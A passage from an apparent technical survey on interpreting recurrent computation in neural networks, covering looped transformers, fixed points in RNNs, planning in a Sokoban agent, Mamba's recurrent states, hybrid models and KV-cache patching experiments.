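Reusing the last keys and values was almost as good as computing new ones, which seems to contradict the freezing results. Training may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues scored the prediction after every loop and strongly favoured early stops, so the model learned to produce good early states. The tests also differ, because Zhou's task fails if one step in a chain fails, whereas an average over ordinary text can stay good even if predictions get worse for a few tokens that depend on exact earlier results.

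Wu and colleagues don't know why reuse works. If the stopped tokens had continued, their keys and values would have differed from the reused ones by 13–26%, so their states were still changing when they stopped. On Ouro, with the setting that stopped tokens earliest, reuse did no better than keeping only the first token's entries visible. In Huang and colleagues' test, Ouro's loops also couldn't share one set of keys and values.

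Letting stopped tokens keep updating avoids the problem but gives up much of the saving. When Wu and colleagues generated 32 texts together, each token's prediction came from the loop where it stopped, but its state kept updating until the slowest token in the batch had finished. Quality did not drop, but the batch needed 4.4 loops on average instead of 2.8.

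## Does each pass perform the same operation?

In Liang and colleagues' models, the same weights apply a relation on one loop and skip it two loops later, because the relation's state has changed from live to consumed. Other looped models add a few parameters specific to each loop, which the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) calls relaxed sharing. Under strict sharing, every loop uses the same weights, so any difference between loops must come from the state each loop receives.

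A state made of two numbers is enough to show how. Let x be the content and s a setting that never changes, and let every pass compute

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + s

Starting from 5, the network counts 5, 6, 7 if s is 0 and 5, 7, 9 if s is 1. A probe for x would find 5 at the start of both runs, but the next pass adds 1 in the first run and 2 in the second. Within the first run, x changes on every pass while the operation, adding 1, stays the same. Recurring representations and recurring operations therefore need separate tests.

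### Why late loops look alike

Some looped models repeat the same stages of attention on every loop, and Huginn's average Jacobian maps for loops 8 and 12 were almost identical, which suggests a repeated operation. However, *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) points out that such matches are inevitable once a loop has reached a fixed point. The same state then enters the same weights every time, so the Jacobians, attention patterns and learned features must all match, and skipping a loop changes nothing. These matches don't show what the earlier loops did. Huginn usually settles, which may partly explain why its maps match.

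The team trained 64 small looped models on two bit-string tasks. All of them solved strings of the training length, but their accuracy on longer strings ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. Jacobian similarity between loops was high throughout and didn't predict which models would do well on longer strings. Researchers have to look at the loops before the answer settles to find out what a loop does.

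### How much one loop accomplishes

Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded when each position's answer reached its final value. In their main tasks, each symbol stands for a rearrangement of a few objects, and at every position the model must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. In the models that learned this, the frontier advanced by a nearly constant number of positions per loop. Its speed matched the minimum that training required, which is the input length divided by the number of loops. The table gives the median speeds for rearrangements of four objects.

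| Loops allowed for n symbols | Positions per loop required | Positions per loop measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Further training with a different number of loops changed how many positions the models solved per loop. Models that solved one position per loop rose to 2.4 with fewer loops, and models that started at 2.4 slowed to 1.2 with more. The rule also fits Zhou and colleagues' models, which trained with one loop per symbol and solved one position per loop. But on a harder set of 60 rearrangements, models that needed to solve four positions per loop managed only about 2.5. On the much easier task of tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, models never solved fewer than one position per loop.

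A frontier that moves at a constant speed is good evidence of a repeated procedure, and patching supported this interpretation. Replacing the state at one position partway through a run damaged only later positions that the frontier had not yet passed.

Two models can both work step by step but differ in whether they depend on their stored results staying intact. The team replaced the states of positions that were already solved with states from another input. A model for four objects kept the other input's answers in 97–100% of cases, so it depended on the stored results. A model for the 60 harder rearrangements returned to its own input's answers in 99% of cases, so it did not depend on them.

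*Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, by Jiaju Wu, Yi Hu and Muhan Zhang (2026), reports less regular progress. Each prompt lists the links in a ten-node graph, where each node leads to exactly one node, and the model must predict where a walk of a given number of steps will end. The models run a two-layer block six or eight times and were scored only on their final answer during training. To follow the walk, the researchers gave the models eight-step walks around a ten-node ring and applied the output layer after every loop.

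Five of the twelve eight-loop models mostly advanced one node per loop. Two others advanced two nodes on each of four loops and then stayed at the answer. Some models changed pace within a single run. One six-loop model advanced by 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 nodes on loops 2 to 6. Another moved by 2, 8, 0, 7 and 1, which is hard to interpret as a walk.

Completing eight steps in eight loops requires only one step per loop, so the models that took two steps in a loop did more than the minimum. Zhang and colleagues scored the answer at every position, whereas a model scored only on its final answer has more freedom in how it computes that answer. The readouts follow the most common prediction over 5,120 examples, but a loop that leaves the prediction unchanged may still be computing something.

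### Steering a frozen loop

Readouts can show that progress varies, but not what determines it. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because an edit acts on every loop. When Zhang and colleagues altered weights that seemed important for certain loops, the damage was no greater on those loops than on others. Wu, Hu and Zhang instead left the weights alone and changed the state, by placing a linear map J in front of an extra loop:

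h(t+1) = F(J(h(t)))

One experiment took a six-loop model that had just finished an eight-step question and trained two maps, one to make the next loop output the node one step further on and the other to make it output the node two steps further on. Each map changes every token's state separately, so it can't move information about the graph between positions. The frozen shared block, F, has to do that.

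On graphs that were new to both the model and the maps, the extra loop produced the next node in 48.2% of cases without a map and in 99.6% with the one-step map. With the two-step map, it produced the node two steps ahead in 98.2% of cases. The prompt, the weights and the state before the map was applied were the same each time, so the change to the state must have changed which node the loop produced.

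The researchers then applied the maps before each further loop. The table shows the results on another set of graphs, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Map before every loop | After 1 loop | After 2 | After 3 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 9.7% |
| Two-step | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.6% |

The order of the maps also mattered. A one-step map followed by a two-step map reached the node three steps on in 65.3% of cases, and the reverse order reached it in 74.5%. The order would make no difference if the maps switched between two clean operations. One likely reason for the decline is that the researchers had trained the maps on ordinary states from the sixth loop, not on the states that a steered loop produces. Training the maps for repeated use helped only on the loops that the training covered. In a separate group of models with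 maps trained up to loop 16, accuracy on ring-shaped graphs fell from 97.4% on loops 9–16 to 35.1% on loops 17–32.

### Where a head looks and what it finds

To see how a changed state redirects the block, Wu, Hu and Zhang patched its attention heads. A head's output combines its attention pattern with the values, which are what each position supplies:

head output = pattern × values

Patching a head's output transfers the content that the donor run retrieved. Patching only its attention pattern transfers the positions the donor attended to, while the recipient's own values supply the content. Suppose the donor run is at node C in a graph with the link C → D, and the recipient is at node A in a graph with the links A → B and C → E.

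| Patch | Link that the head reads | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A → B, in the recipient's graph | B |
| Pattern | C → E, in the recipient's graph | E |
| Output | C → D, in the donor's graph | D |

The prediction of E is the most informative, because neither run would give that answer by itself. In the graph models, the pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. These are averages over three models that the researchers chose because their readouts advanced by both one and two nodes.

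The researchers repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B after fine-tuning it on sentences about ten people passing a letter to one another, with questions of one to four steps. They then froze the model and trained a map, which acts before loops 2, 3 and 4, on questions of one to eight steps. When they patched sixteen heads on the fourth loop, the pattern patch gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of cases and the output patch in 93.8%. Patching the patterns of sixteen other heads in the same layers left almost every answer unchanged.

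Next, they tested whether patterns alone could reproduce the map's effect. They asked Ouro 256 eight-step questions, which it could not answer without the map.

| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Without the map | 0 |
| With the map | 251 |
| Without the map, but with patterns from the steered run | 248 |
| Without the map, but with values from the steered run | 0 |
| With the map, but with patterns from the unsteered run | 0 |

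Steered patterns from the wrong loop or from an unrelated graph also gave no correct answers. In the graph models, steered patterns had only a partial effect, raising one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Exchanging the second layer's patterns between the one-step and two-step runs had a larger effect. The run with the one-step map then gave the two-step answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%, and the reverse exchange raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

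These patches use different graphs or different maps, so they are stronger tests than those that only repair a damaged run. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found that restoring a head's activation can repair a run on the same prompt without transferring the computation to another prompt.

Still, an attention pattern can result from a computation as well as cause one. The sixteen heads in Ouro are near the end of its last loop. By then, the steered run may already have followed most of the eight links, and its pattern may point to the sentence that contains the answer. The 248 correct answers show that the pattern carries the effect of the map, but not that the map made the earlier loops work differently. The heads may perform the same lookup in every run, with the state determining which link they look up.

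### Putting a later query into an earlier loop

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* tested attention in the released Ouro models without any learned map. Each prompt describes who has which box and which colour is in each box, and ends with a two-step question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" On the first loop, the smaller model answered 58.3% of these correctly and the larger one 65.3%. By the third loop, they answered 93.8% and 99.5% correctly. Both models answered nearly all the one-step questions correctly from the first loop.

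In attention, a query helps determine which positions the model reads information from. The researchers took the queries from the final position on loop 3 and inserted them at the same layers and heads on loop 1, using questions that each model got wrong on loop 1 and right on loop 3. The inserted queries corrected 89.8% of these answers in the smaller model and 96.9% in the larger one, compared with 23.7% and 20.6% for queries from another question. With four possible colours, chance is 25%. So loop 1 could already do the final lookup if it received the right queries.

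The researchers also moved queries between prompts in which the same person had different boxes. The most common answer, in 45–48% of cases, was the colour that the recipient prompt gave for the donor's box, which is the same kind of result as E in the graph example. But in the larger model, another 35% of answers followed the position of the donor's answer in the list, so the queries may encode a place in the text as well as a box.

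The test doesn't show that changing one state at the start of the loop would be enough, because it supplies later information at every layer. It also worked poorly on natural questions. In the larger model, later queries corrected 33.6% of errors, compared with 19.4% for queries from another question. The smaller model showed no clear benefit.

A head can change what it retrieves without changing its general role. Olszowiec and colleagues described each head in the last looped layer by eight statistics about where it attends. They then divided how far a head's statistics moved between loops by the typical gap between two heads, so a ratio of 0 means that the head never changes. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 across eight models, and heads kept their identities in all of them. Ouro-1.4B had the highest ratio, but about half of the movement was common to all its heads.

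A head can keep its role while reading from further back. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) added a LoRA, a small trainable change to the weights, to Ouro. Most of the heads that began to read further back had previously read no further than the preceding link in a chain. When the LoRA acted only on the first loop, later loops still read several lines back with their original weights, because the state they received had changed.

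### Models grown by copying layers

Layers might perform the same operation even if they don't share weights. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Growing to Looping* by comparing looped models with depth-grown ones. Growing starts from a shallow network and repeatedly duplicates layers in the middle. The copies begin with identical weights but then train separately, so the finished model shares no weights between layers.

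The team compared four models with 24 layers of computation: an ordinary transformer, a grown model, a fully looped model that runs four layers six times, and a model that loops only its middle. The last has four separate layers at each end and runs four middle layers four times. In the grown model and both looped models, the contribution of attention rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, even though the grown model's layers had separate weights.

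Swapping even a single layer in the middle of the network did far more damage to the fully looped model than to the other three, both on predicting the last word of a passage and on tracing the values of variables. Swapping blocks of two layers gave the same result. The order of the layers within a loop therefore matters a great deal in the fully looped model, which suggests that they perform distinct functions. Weight sharing can't fully explain this sensitivity, because the model that loops only its middle was about as robust to swaps as the grown model. The fully looped model may also be more sensitive because it has just four distinct layers to do everything, including reading the input and preparing the output.

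Repeating a block tests whether each loop performs the same procedure more directly than swapping layers, which tests whether their order matters. When the team ran a middle block of four layers one or two extra times, without further training, the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task rose to as much as twice its original level. The ordinary transformer rarely benefited. At least part of what the grown block does can therefore be useful when applied again to its own output, although more than two repetitions often made the results worse.

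Individual attention heads can also recur in both looped and grown models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. In a looped model, strong induction heads appeared at the same places in both runs of the shared block. In a grown model, twelve strong induction heads came from four heads in the original four-layer network. A model may therefore perform a similar operation at several depths because its layers were copied and stayed similar, even if they don't share weights.

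### Does the map select an ability or add one?

Wu, Hu and Zhang conclude that their maps select computations that the frozen model had already learned. Their main evidence comes from five pairs of graph models. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same examples, but during training one was scored only on the final answer and the other on the correct node after every loop. The researchers then fitted the same kinds of map to both models and ran one more loop.

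| Training | Extra loop without a map | One-step map | Two-step map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5% correct | 50.5% correct |
| Every step | Moves on one node | 100% correct | 13.2% correct |

Models that had learned to take one step at a time were easy to steer by one step but hard to steer by two. The six-loop models showed a similar pattern. Three of them naturally advanced two nodes per loop, and applying the two-step map twice succeeded in 85–98% of cases, compared with 18–23% for applying the one-step map twice.

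This is good evidence that the result depends on what the frozen model has learned, but it doesn't prove that the model already had the whole ability. The map may have added part of it, especially in the Ouro experiments. Ouro's fine-tuning on the letter task stopped at four steps, and the model answered none of the eight-step questions without the map. The map has about 4.2 million parameters, and its training included eight-step questions.

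An experiment with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model that the researchers adapted to run in loops, helps separate the two contributions. The model had to repeat a simple operation, such as doubling a number, five to eight times. All runs used the map for the first four loops, then continued in different ways.

| After the fourth loop | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Stop | 25.6% |
| Four more applications of the map alone | 31.3% |
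| Four more loops without the map | 28.6% |
| Four more loops with the map | 89.7% |

Neither the map nor the frozen layers could perform most of this computation alone. The exception was counting forward through the days of the week, where the map alone raised accuracy from 52.3% to 78.1%, so it apparently performed part of the computation itself.

A map might also make an existing operation repeatable. In another experiment, a small model learned to apply up to three relations in a row to an entity. Adding a map between the loops raised its accuracy on chains of 4 to 16 relations from 2.5% to 99.9%. The frozen block may already have been able to apply each relation, but not to start from the state its previous loop had left. If so, the map added no new relation, but it let the combined system follow long chains. Fu and colleagues' blended token vectors and Liang and colleagues' "fresh"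 direction solved a similar problem.

A stricter control would fit the same map, with the same training data, to a frozen model that had never learned to follow links. If accuracy stayed near chance, the ability to follow links must come from the original frozen model's training. If accuracy rose substantially, the map would be supplying some of the procedure.

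## What do networks that recur over time steps show?

In a recurrent network, the input can change at every time step while the state carries over:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), u(t))

Here h is the state and u(t) is the input at step t. Removing Huginn's repeated input put the model in a condition it wasn't trained on, but for a recurrent network a missing input is often part of the task. Researchers can present a stimulus, remove it, and require a response later. If the response is still correct, the state must have kept information about the stimulus during the gap. They can also reset the state to its value at the start of a sequence, a condition that also occurs in training.

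These tests are less decisive when every input repeats the same information. An agent that sees the whole game board before each move could work out its plan from scratch each time, much as a looped model with input injection could on each pass.

### Finding states that stay still

To hold a memory while the input is constant, some part of the state must stay still. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to find the states where a trained network stops or nearly stops. For a network that updates in discrete steps, their method amounts to minimising

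q(h) = ½·‖F(h, u) − h‖²

with the input u held constant. This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step, so it is 0 only at a fixed point. Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points, whereas minimising q also finds unstable ones, which the state leaves in at least one direction. The search starts many times, from states the network visited during its task. Some searches end at slow points, where the state still moves a little.

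The next step is to find the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each of these points. The spectral radius gives only the size of the largest eigenvalue, whereas the full set shows which directions keep a small displacement (an eigenvalue of 1) and which lose it (an eigenvalue closer to 0). (Sussillo and Barak used continuous time, where a lasting displacement has an eigenvalue of 0.)

Take a network with two units, a and b, and no input after the start:

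a(t+1) = 0.75·a(t) + 0.25·b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.25·a(t) + 0.75·b(t)

Its eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.5. The first belongs to the sum of the two units, which never changes, and the second to their difference, which halves on every step. Suppose a brief input sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0.

| Step | a | b | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.25 |
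| 10 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 1 | 0.001 |

The network retains the size of the input but not which unit received it. Anyone recording only unit a would see its activity fall by half and might conclude that the memory was fading. In a trained network, the largest eigenvalue is rarely exactly 1. At 0.99, half of the memory is gone after about 69 steps, and at 0.9 after about seven.

A memory can last even when every eigenvalue at a fixed point indicates decay, as in Kim's networks with two stable states. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each set by brief pulses of +1 or −1. They searched from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. After a small displacement from any of these eight, the state returned to it, so the point it occupied stored the bits. Most of the other fixed points had a single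 unstable direction and lay between the stable ones. As the researchers made a pulse stronger, the state passed closer to one of these points, until it crossed over to a new memory. A looped model that shrinks every small disturbance, as Huginn does, could in principle hold a memory this way.

### Dynamics shared between tasks

Fixed points are easiest to interpret when the input stays constant for long stretches. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* notes that the input does this in a set of 15 tasks based on cognitive science experiments. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on these tasks to see whether different tasks use the same dynamics.

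In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits after the direction disappears, and then responds in that direction. During the wait, the network's state settled on a ring of fixed points, and its position on the ring recorded the direction. Before the direction appeared, the state rested at a separate point in the middle of the ring. The weights and input were the same in both periods, so the fixed points were also the same, and only the state could have carried the direction forward.

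During the wait, the ring had no effect on the network's output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into a position where it did. To check that it was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs in small steps and located the fixed points for each blend. They found a ring at every step, and it moved smoothly from one step to the next. A lens based on the output weights would not have shown the remembered direction until the response began, even though the network's state held it throughout the wait.

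The team calls this kind of recurring structure a dynamical motif. The network reuses a way of processing content, but the content can differ each time. For example, a ring can store any direction for any task that needs one.

To find motifs in networks trained on all 15 tasks, the team measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period of each task. They grouped units that varied in the same periods, and periods that involved the same units. Periods with similar demands tended to fall into the same group. The team also blended the inputs that identify the tasks, which confirmed some of the sharing. Two tasks that required memory of a direction used the same ring, and two that required memory of a category used the same pair of stable points. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the blend. The team cautions that another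 route between the inputs might have avoided the jump, so the method gives stronger evidence that tasks share a motif than that they don't.

Next, they silenced groups of units for whole trials. Removing the delayed-response group harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points during the stimulus hardly changed, but the ring no longer rotated properly into the position where the output weights could read it. Removing a group associated with responding in the opposite direction barely changed the fixed points for responding in the same direction. The boundaries between groups depend on an arbitrary threshold, and for some memory motifs the researchers had to remove two neighbouring groups together. In networks whose units could take negative values, the motifs didn't line up with individual units, so this way of finding groups to remove would not have worked.

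The networks could also reuse motifs in a new task. The team froze the recurrent weights and trained only the input that identified the new task, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks that had learned two tasks with the necessary motifs learned it about as quickly as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks without the opposite-direction motif learned much more slowly. A constant input can therefore select operations that frozen weights already perform, much as Wu, Hu and Zhang's maps did in looped transformers.

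### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examine a type of agent called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. The state carries over between ticks and between moves, and the network receives the current board on every tick. Each layer's state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the squares of the board.

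Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off each square. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. These probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself. Their predictions across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

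The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became a better prediction of the agent's later moves, although neither the board nor the weights changed. An agent that rebuilt its plan from the board alone on every step would have produced the same plan each time, so the state must have carried partial results forward.

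The agent also gets extra ticks without being forced to stand still. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, it often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. The decoded plans were worse than usual when these detours began, and they improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early detours.

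To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' directions to the state to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90–99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56–81%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effects in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that much of the plan can be read without a probe. Individual channels represent movements in particular directions, so high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe. For box movements, the figures were 86% and 83%. The researchers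 attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The researchers also found that the same small sets of weights build the plan on each tick by extending routes a few squares, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets an alternative develop. The network therefore repeats the same operation on a changing plan. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

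### Does the plan persist between moves?

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues first classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the plan. They then erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute those channels from a recent board and the intact channels.

| Channels without their stored values | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
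| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows involve the same number of channels, so the agent depends on plans stored from earlier steps. With all the path channels reset, it still solved about two fifths as many levels as before, so it can apparently rebuild enough of a plan for some levels, perhaps with help from the other channels.

A cruder intervention replaced the entire hidden state with its average at the start of every step, and the agent then solved no levels. This probably overstates how much the network depends on memory, because the network may never encounter an average state. The ConvLSTM design also includes a cell state for long-term storage. Replacing that with its average reduced the number of levels solved by only 21%, so a network's design is a poor guide to where it keeps its memory.

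The way the plan changes after a move also suggests that it persists. When the agent moves, the new board triggers negative signals that delete the completed move from the stored plan. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel holds the second move until the first is done. A network that planned from scratch on every move would have little use for either mechanism.

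Other evidence points towards rebuilding. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, researchers edited an inferior plan into the agent's state. When they stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. However, they had edited only one square at a time, and the rest of the state still contained information that contradicted the edit. The agent could have used that information, the board, or both, and the same ambiguity applies to Ouro's recovery from narrow edits. The board alone can be enough to form a plan, since the comparison network without memory formed one before every move.

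The DRC agent probably carries its plan from move to move and uses each new board to update and repair it. The reset experiment is the strongest evidence for this. That evidence comes mainly from one trained network, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four others.

### What Mamba's state holds

State-space models apply recurrence over time to language. The best known is Mamba, in which each layer has a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a companion to their work on looped models, write the update in simplified form as

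s(t) = A(t)·s(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

y(t) = C(t)·s(t) + D(t)·x(t)

Here x is the input to the recurrence and y is its output. The first line has the same form as the toy network's update, except that A and B can change with each token. Mamba can therefore keep nearly all of its state at one token and overwrite much of it at the next. A pure Mamba model has no attention, so information from earlier tokens can reach later ones only through the state and a short convolution in each layer that mixes the last few tokens.

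One test compares a Mamba block's normal output with its output when the state is zeroed at every position. *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did this for blocks trained as part of a method for adapting language models. The difference was 13% of the output vector's length near the start of a prompt and about 62% further on. The state has a large effect on the output, but the test doesn't show what the state contains or whether its content is useful.

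Patching can be more specific. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used it to find where Mamba recalls facts. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used it to study how the 24-layer Mamba-130M continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the model tends to predict B when A appears again. The researchers replaced one layer's state just before the second A with the state from a text in which a different token had followed the first A. This reduced the score for B most at layer 17 and somewhat at layer 20, and had little effect at most other layers.

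They then looked for where the pair entered layer 17's state. It entered one token later than expected, at the token after B, where the short convolution combined A and B. Someone who patched only the information entering the state at B would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the state didn't store the pair. The researchers don't know why the pair enters one token late.

Probing these states is harder because they are so large. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a study of how Mamba models retrieve entries from a phone book, trains linear probes with about 21 million parameters per layer on 12,000 examples. Memorisation is a particular risk with probes this large. A poor score can also mislead, because it might reflect the method of extraction rather than missing content. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that Mamba-130M's outputs for different tokens point in very similar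 directions, and that one way of using the raw state made the extracted representations collapse completely.

Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to the recurrent states of several Mamba models instead of training a probe. They used six types of task with known intermediate concepts and scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked those concepts. In Mamba-2, the state lens scored higher than the residual-stream lens on all six types. The table shows four of them.

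| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

On lists of 80 words, earlier words could stay readable in Mamba's state while their visibility in the residual stream changed. A study of only the residual stream would therefore underestimate what Mamba retains.

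Editing the recurrent state alone could also make a model name a different concept. But in two-step questions, the edited models often gave the inserted concept instead of the answer that should follow from it. For example, if an edit replaced Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, the model might answer "Mexico" instead of "Spanish". Such an edit influences the output, but it doesn't show that the next step of reasoning can use the new content.

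### Two kinds of memory in one model

Hybrid models combine attention layers, which store keys and values for each earlier token in a cache, with recurrent layers, which compress the text into a state of fixed size. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B each process a context, kept only the cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The table gives approximate accuracy as a share of the full model's.

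| Kept from the context | Looking up an item | Answering in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Attention cache only | 64–98% | 1% |
| Recurrent state only | 0% | 70–80% |

Resetting one memory while keeping the other creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so some of these failures could be due to damage. The researchers therefore paired the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to use. In at least 99% of cases, the answer was the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested in the context that supplied the state. Damage alone would be very unlikely to produce this result.

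The cache and the recurrent state differ in more than the age of the information they hold. With just the cache, a model told to answer only in French could name the requested language, but when greeted, it replied in English. With just the recurrent state, it replied in French. The state also preserved general themes better than exact words. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly accepted "sleep" as a listed word. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely when only one of its two parts had appeared.

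These results don't rule out that a recurrent state can store exact items. Afendulev and colleagues point out that models with no attention can retrieve some of them, so training may lead a model that has both to use attention for retrieval. A hybrid's recurrent state might even contain items that the model doesn't use, but the team didn't train probes to check. The cache also brings back a difficulty that pure Mamba avoids, because attention can retrieve content that the recurrent state didn't carry forward.

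## What do ordinary language models reuse from one token to the next?

An ordinary language model runs all its layers once for each token. Each pass uses information from earlier passes only through the text, including the token the model has just added, and the cache, which stores the keys and values from earlier positions for attention to read. The final hidden state of one pass doesn't become the starting state of the next.

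### What the cache carries over

At each position, every layer computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state. Attention compares the current query with the stored keys to determine how much of each position's value to read. After the pass, the software keeps the keys and values and discards the rest.

| | Pass 1 ("Italy") | Pass 2 ("borders") | Pass 3 ("France") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values for "Italy" | Computed | Reused | Reused |
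| Keys and values for "borders" | – | Computed | Reused |
| Keys and values for "France" | – | – | Computed |
| Query, attention pattern and hidden state | Computed | Computed anew | Computed anew |

Keeping the old keys and values saves time but doesn't change the result. Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so running the model on the whole text again would produce the same keys and values. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once for the same reason.

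It is harder to tell what later passes get from these entries. In the currency riddle, the entry at "boot" might encode only the word, so the final pass would have to work out that the country is Italy. Or the model might have worked that out at an earlier position and stored it in the cache.

The order of the layers limits this reuse. A result that layer 20 computes at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 21 onwards, whereas a looped model can feed it back into the first layer of the block. In an ordinary model, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, far less than a hidden state can hold.

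### Blocking, replacing and rewriting

Three tests separate the routes by which earlier content can reach a later token.

| Test | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Block attention to chosen positions | Whether later passes need to read those positions directly |
| Replace the keys and values there, but keep the text | Whether later passes use what the cache stores there |
| Change a word, but keep the cache for the text after it | Whether later passes use the word itself or what the model has already derived from it |

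Researchers block attention to chosen positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. If the model still gives the same answer, the content may still have come from the blocked positions, because other positions may have picked it up earlier. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) points out that after an outdated record is hidden, its influence remains in every token the model processed while the record was visible. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), models could use information even after the cache had dropped the words that supplied it, because the remaining entries were computed while those words were still there.

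Cache patching is activation patching applied to stored keys and values, and it has that method's general faults. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) uses it to swap entries between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. A useful check is that swapping entries between identical models should change nothing. Researchers can also replace keys and values separately. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes a model that wrote the digit 1 and could continue to either 15 or 17, depending on an earlier edit to its internal state. Replacing only the cached values produced about 54% of the edit's effect on the next digit, compared with about 14% when replacing only the keys. The visible text was the same in each case, so the difference must have come through the cache.

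A related test keeps the text but recomputes its cache. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains models to summarise blocks of their own reasoning and then hides the original blocks. The model computes the summary's cache entries while it can still see the block, so the entries may contain information from the block that is missing from the summary's text. Recomputing them from the summary alone removes any such information, and the paper describes keeping the original entries as critical.

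### Stored conclusions and stored addresses

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models prompts containing a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", followed by the order's status. Li then changed the status to "shipped" and updated the cache only for that word. The models still acted on the old status. In Llama-3.1-8B, the update had essentially none of the effect of processing the new prompt from scratch, but recomputing everything after the status had the full effect.

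To rule out the possibility that the later entries only contained copies of the old status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transferring the later entries between the two prompts transferred the whole decision, while transferring the entry for the changed word had no effect, so the models had stored a conclusion. In three models, eight positions, typically punctuation marks and line breaks, accounted for 74–79% of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions. The contrast was weaker in a replication on other model families, where random positions accounted for 48%.

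When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, updating the status word alone was enough to change its decision, because the model read the status again. The same model can thus reuse a stored conclusion or derive a new one, depending on whether it writes out its reasoning first.

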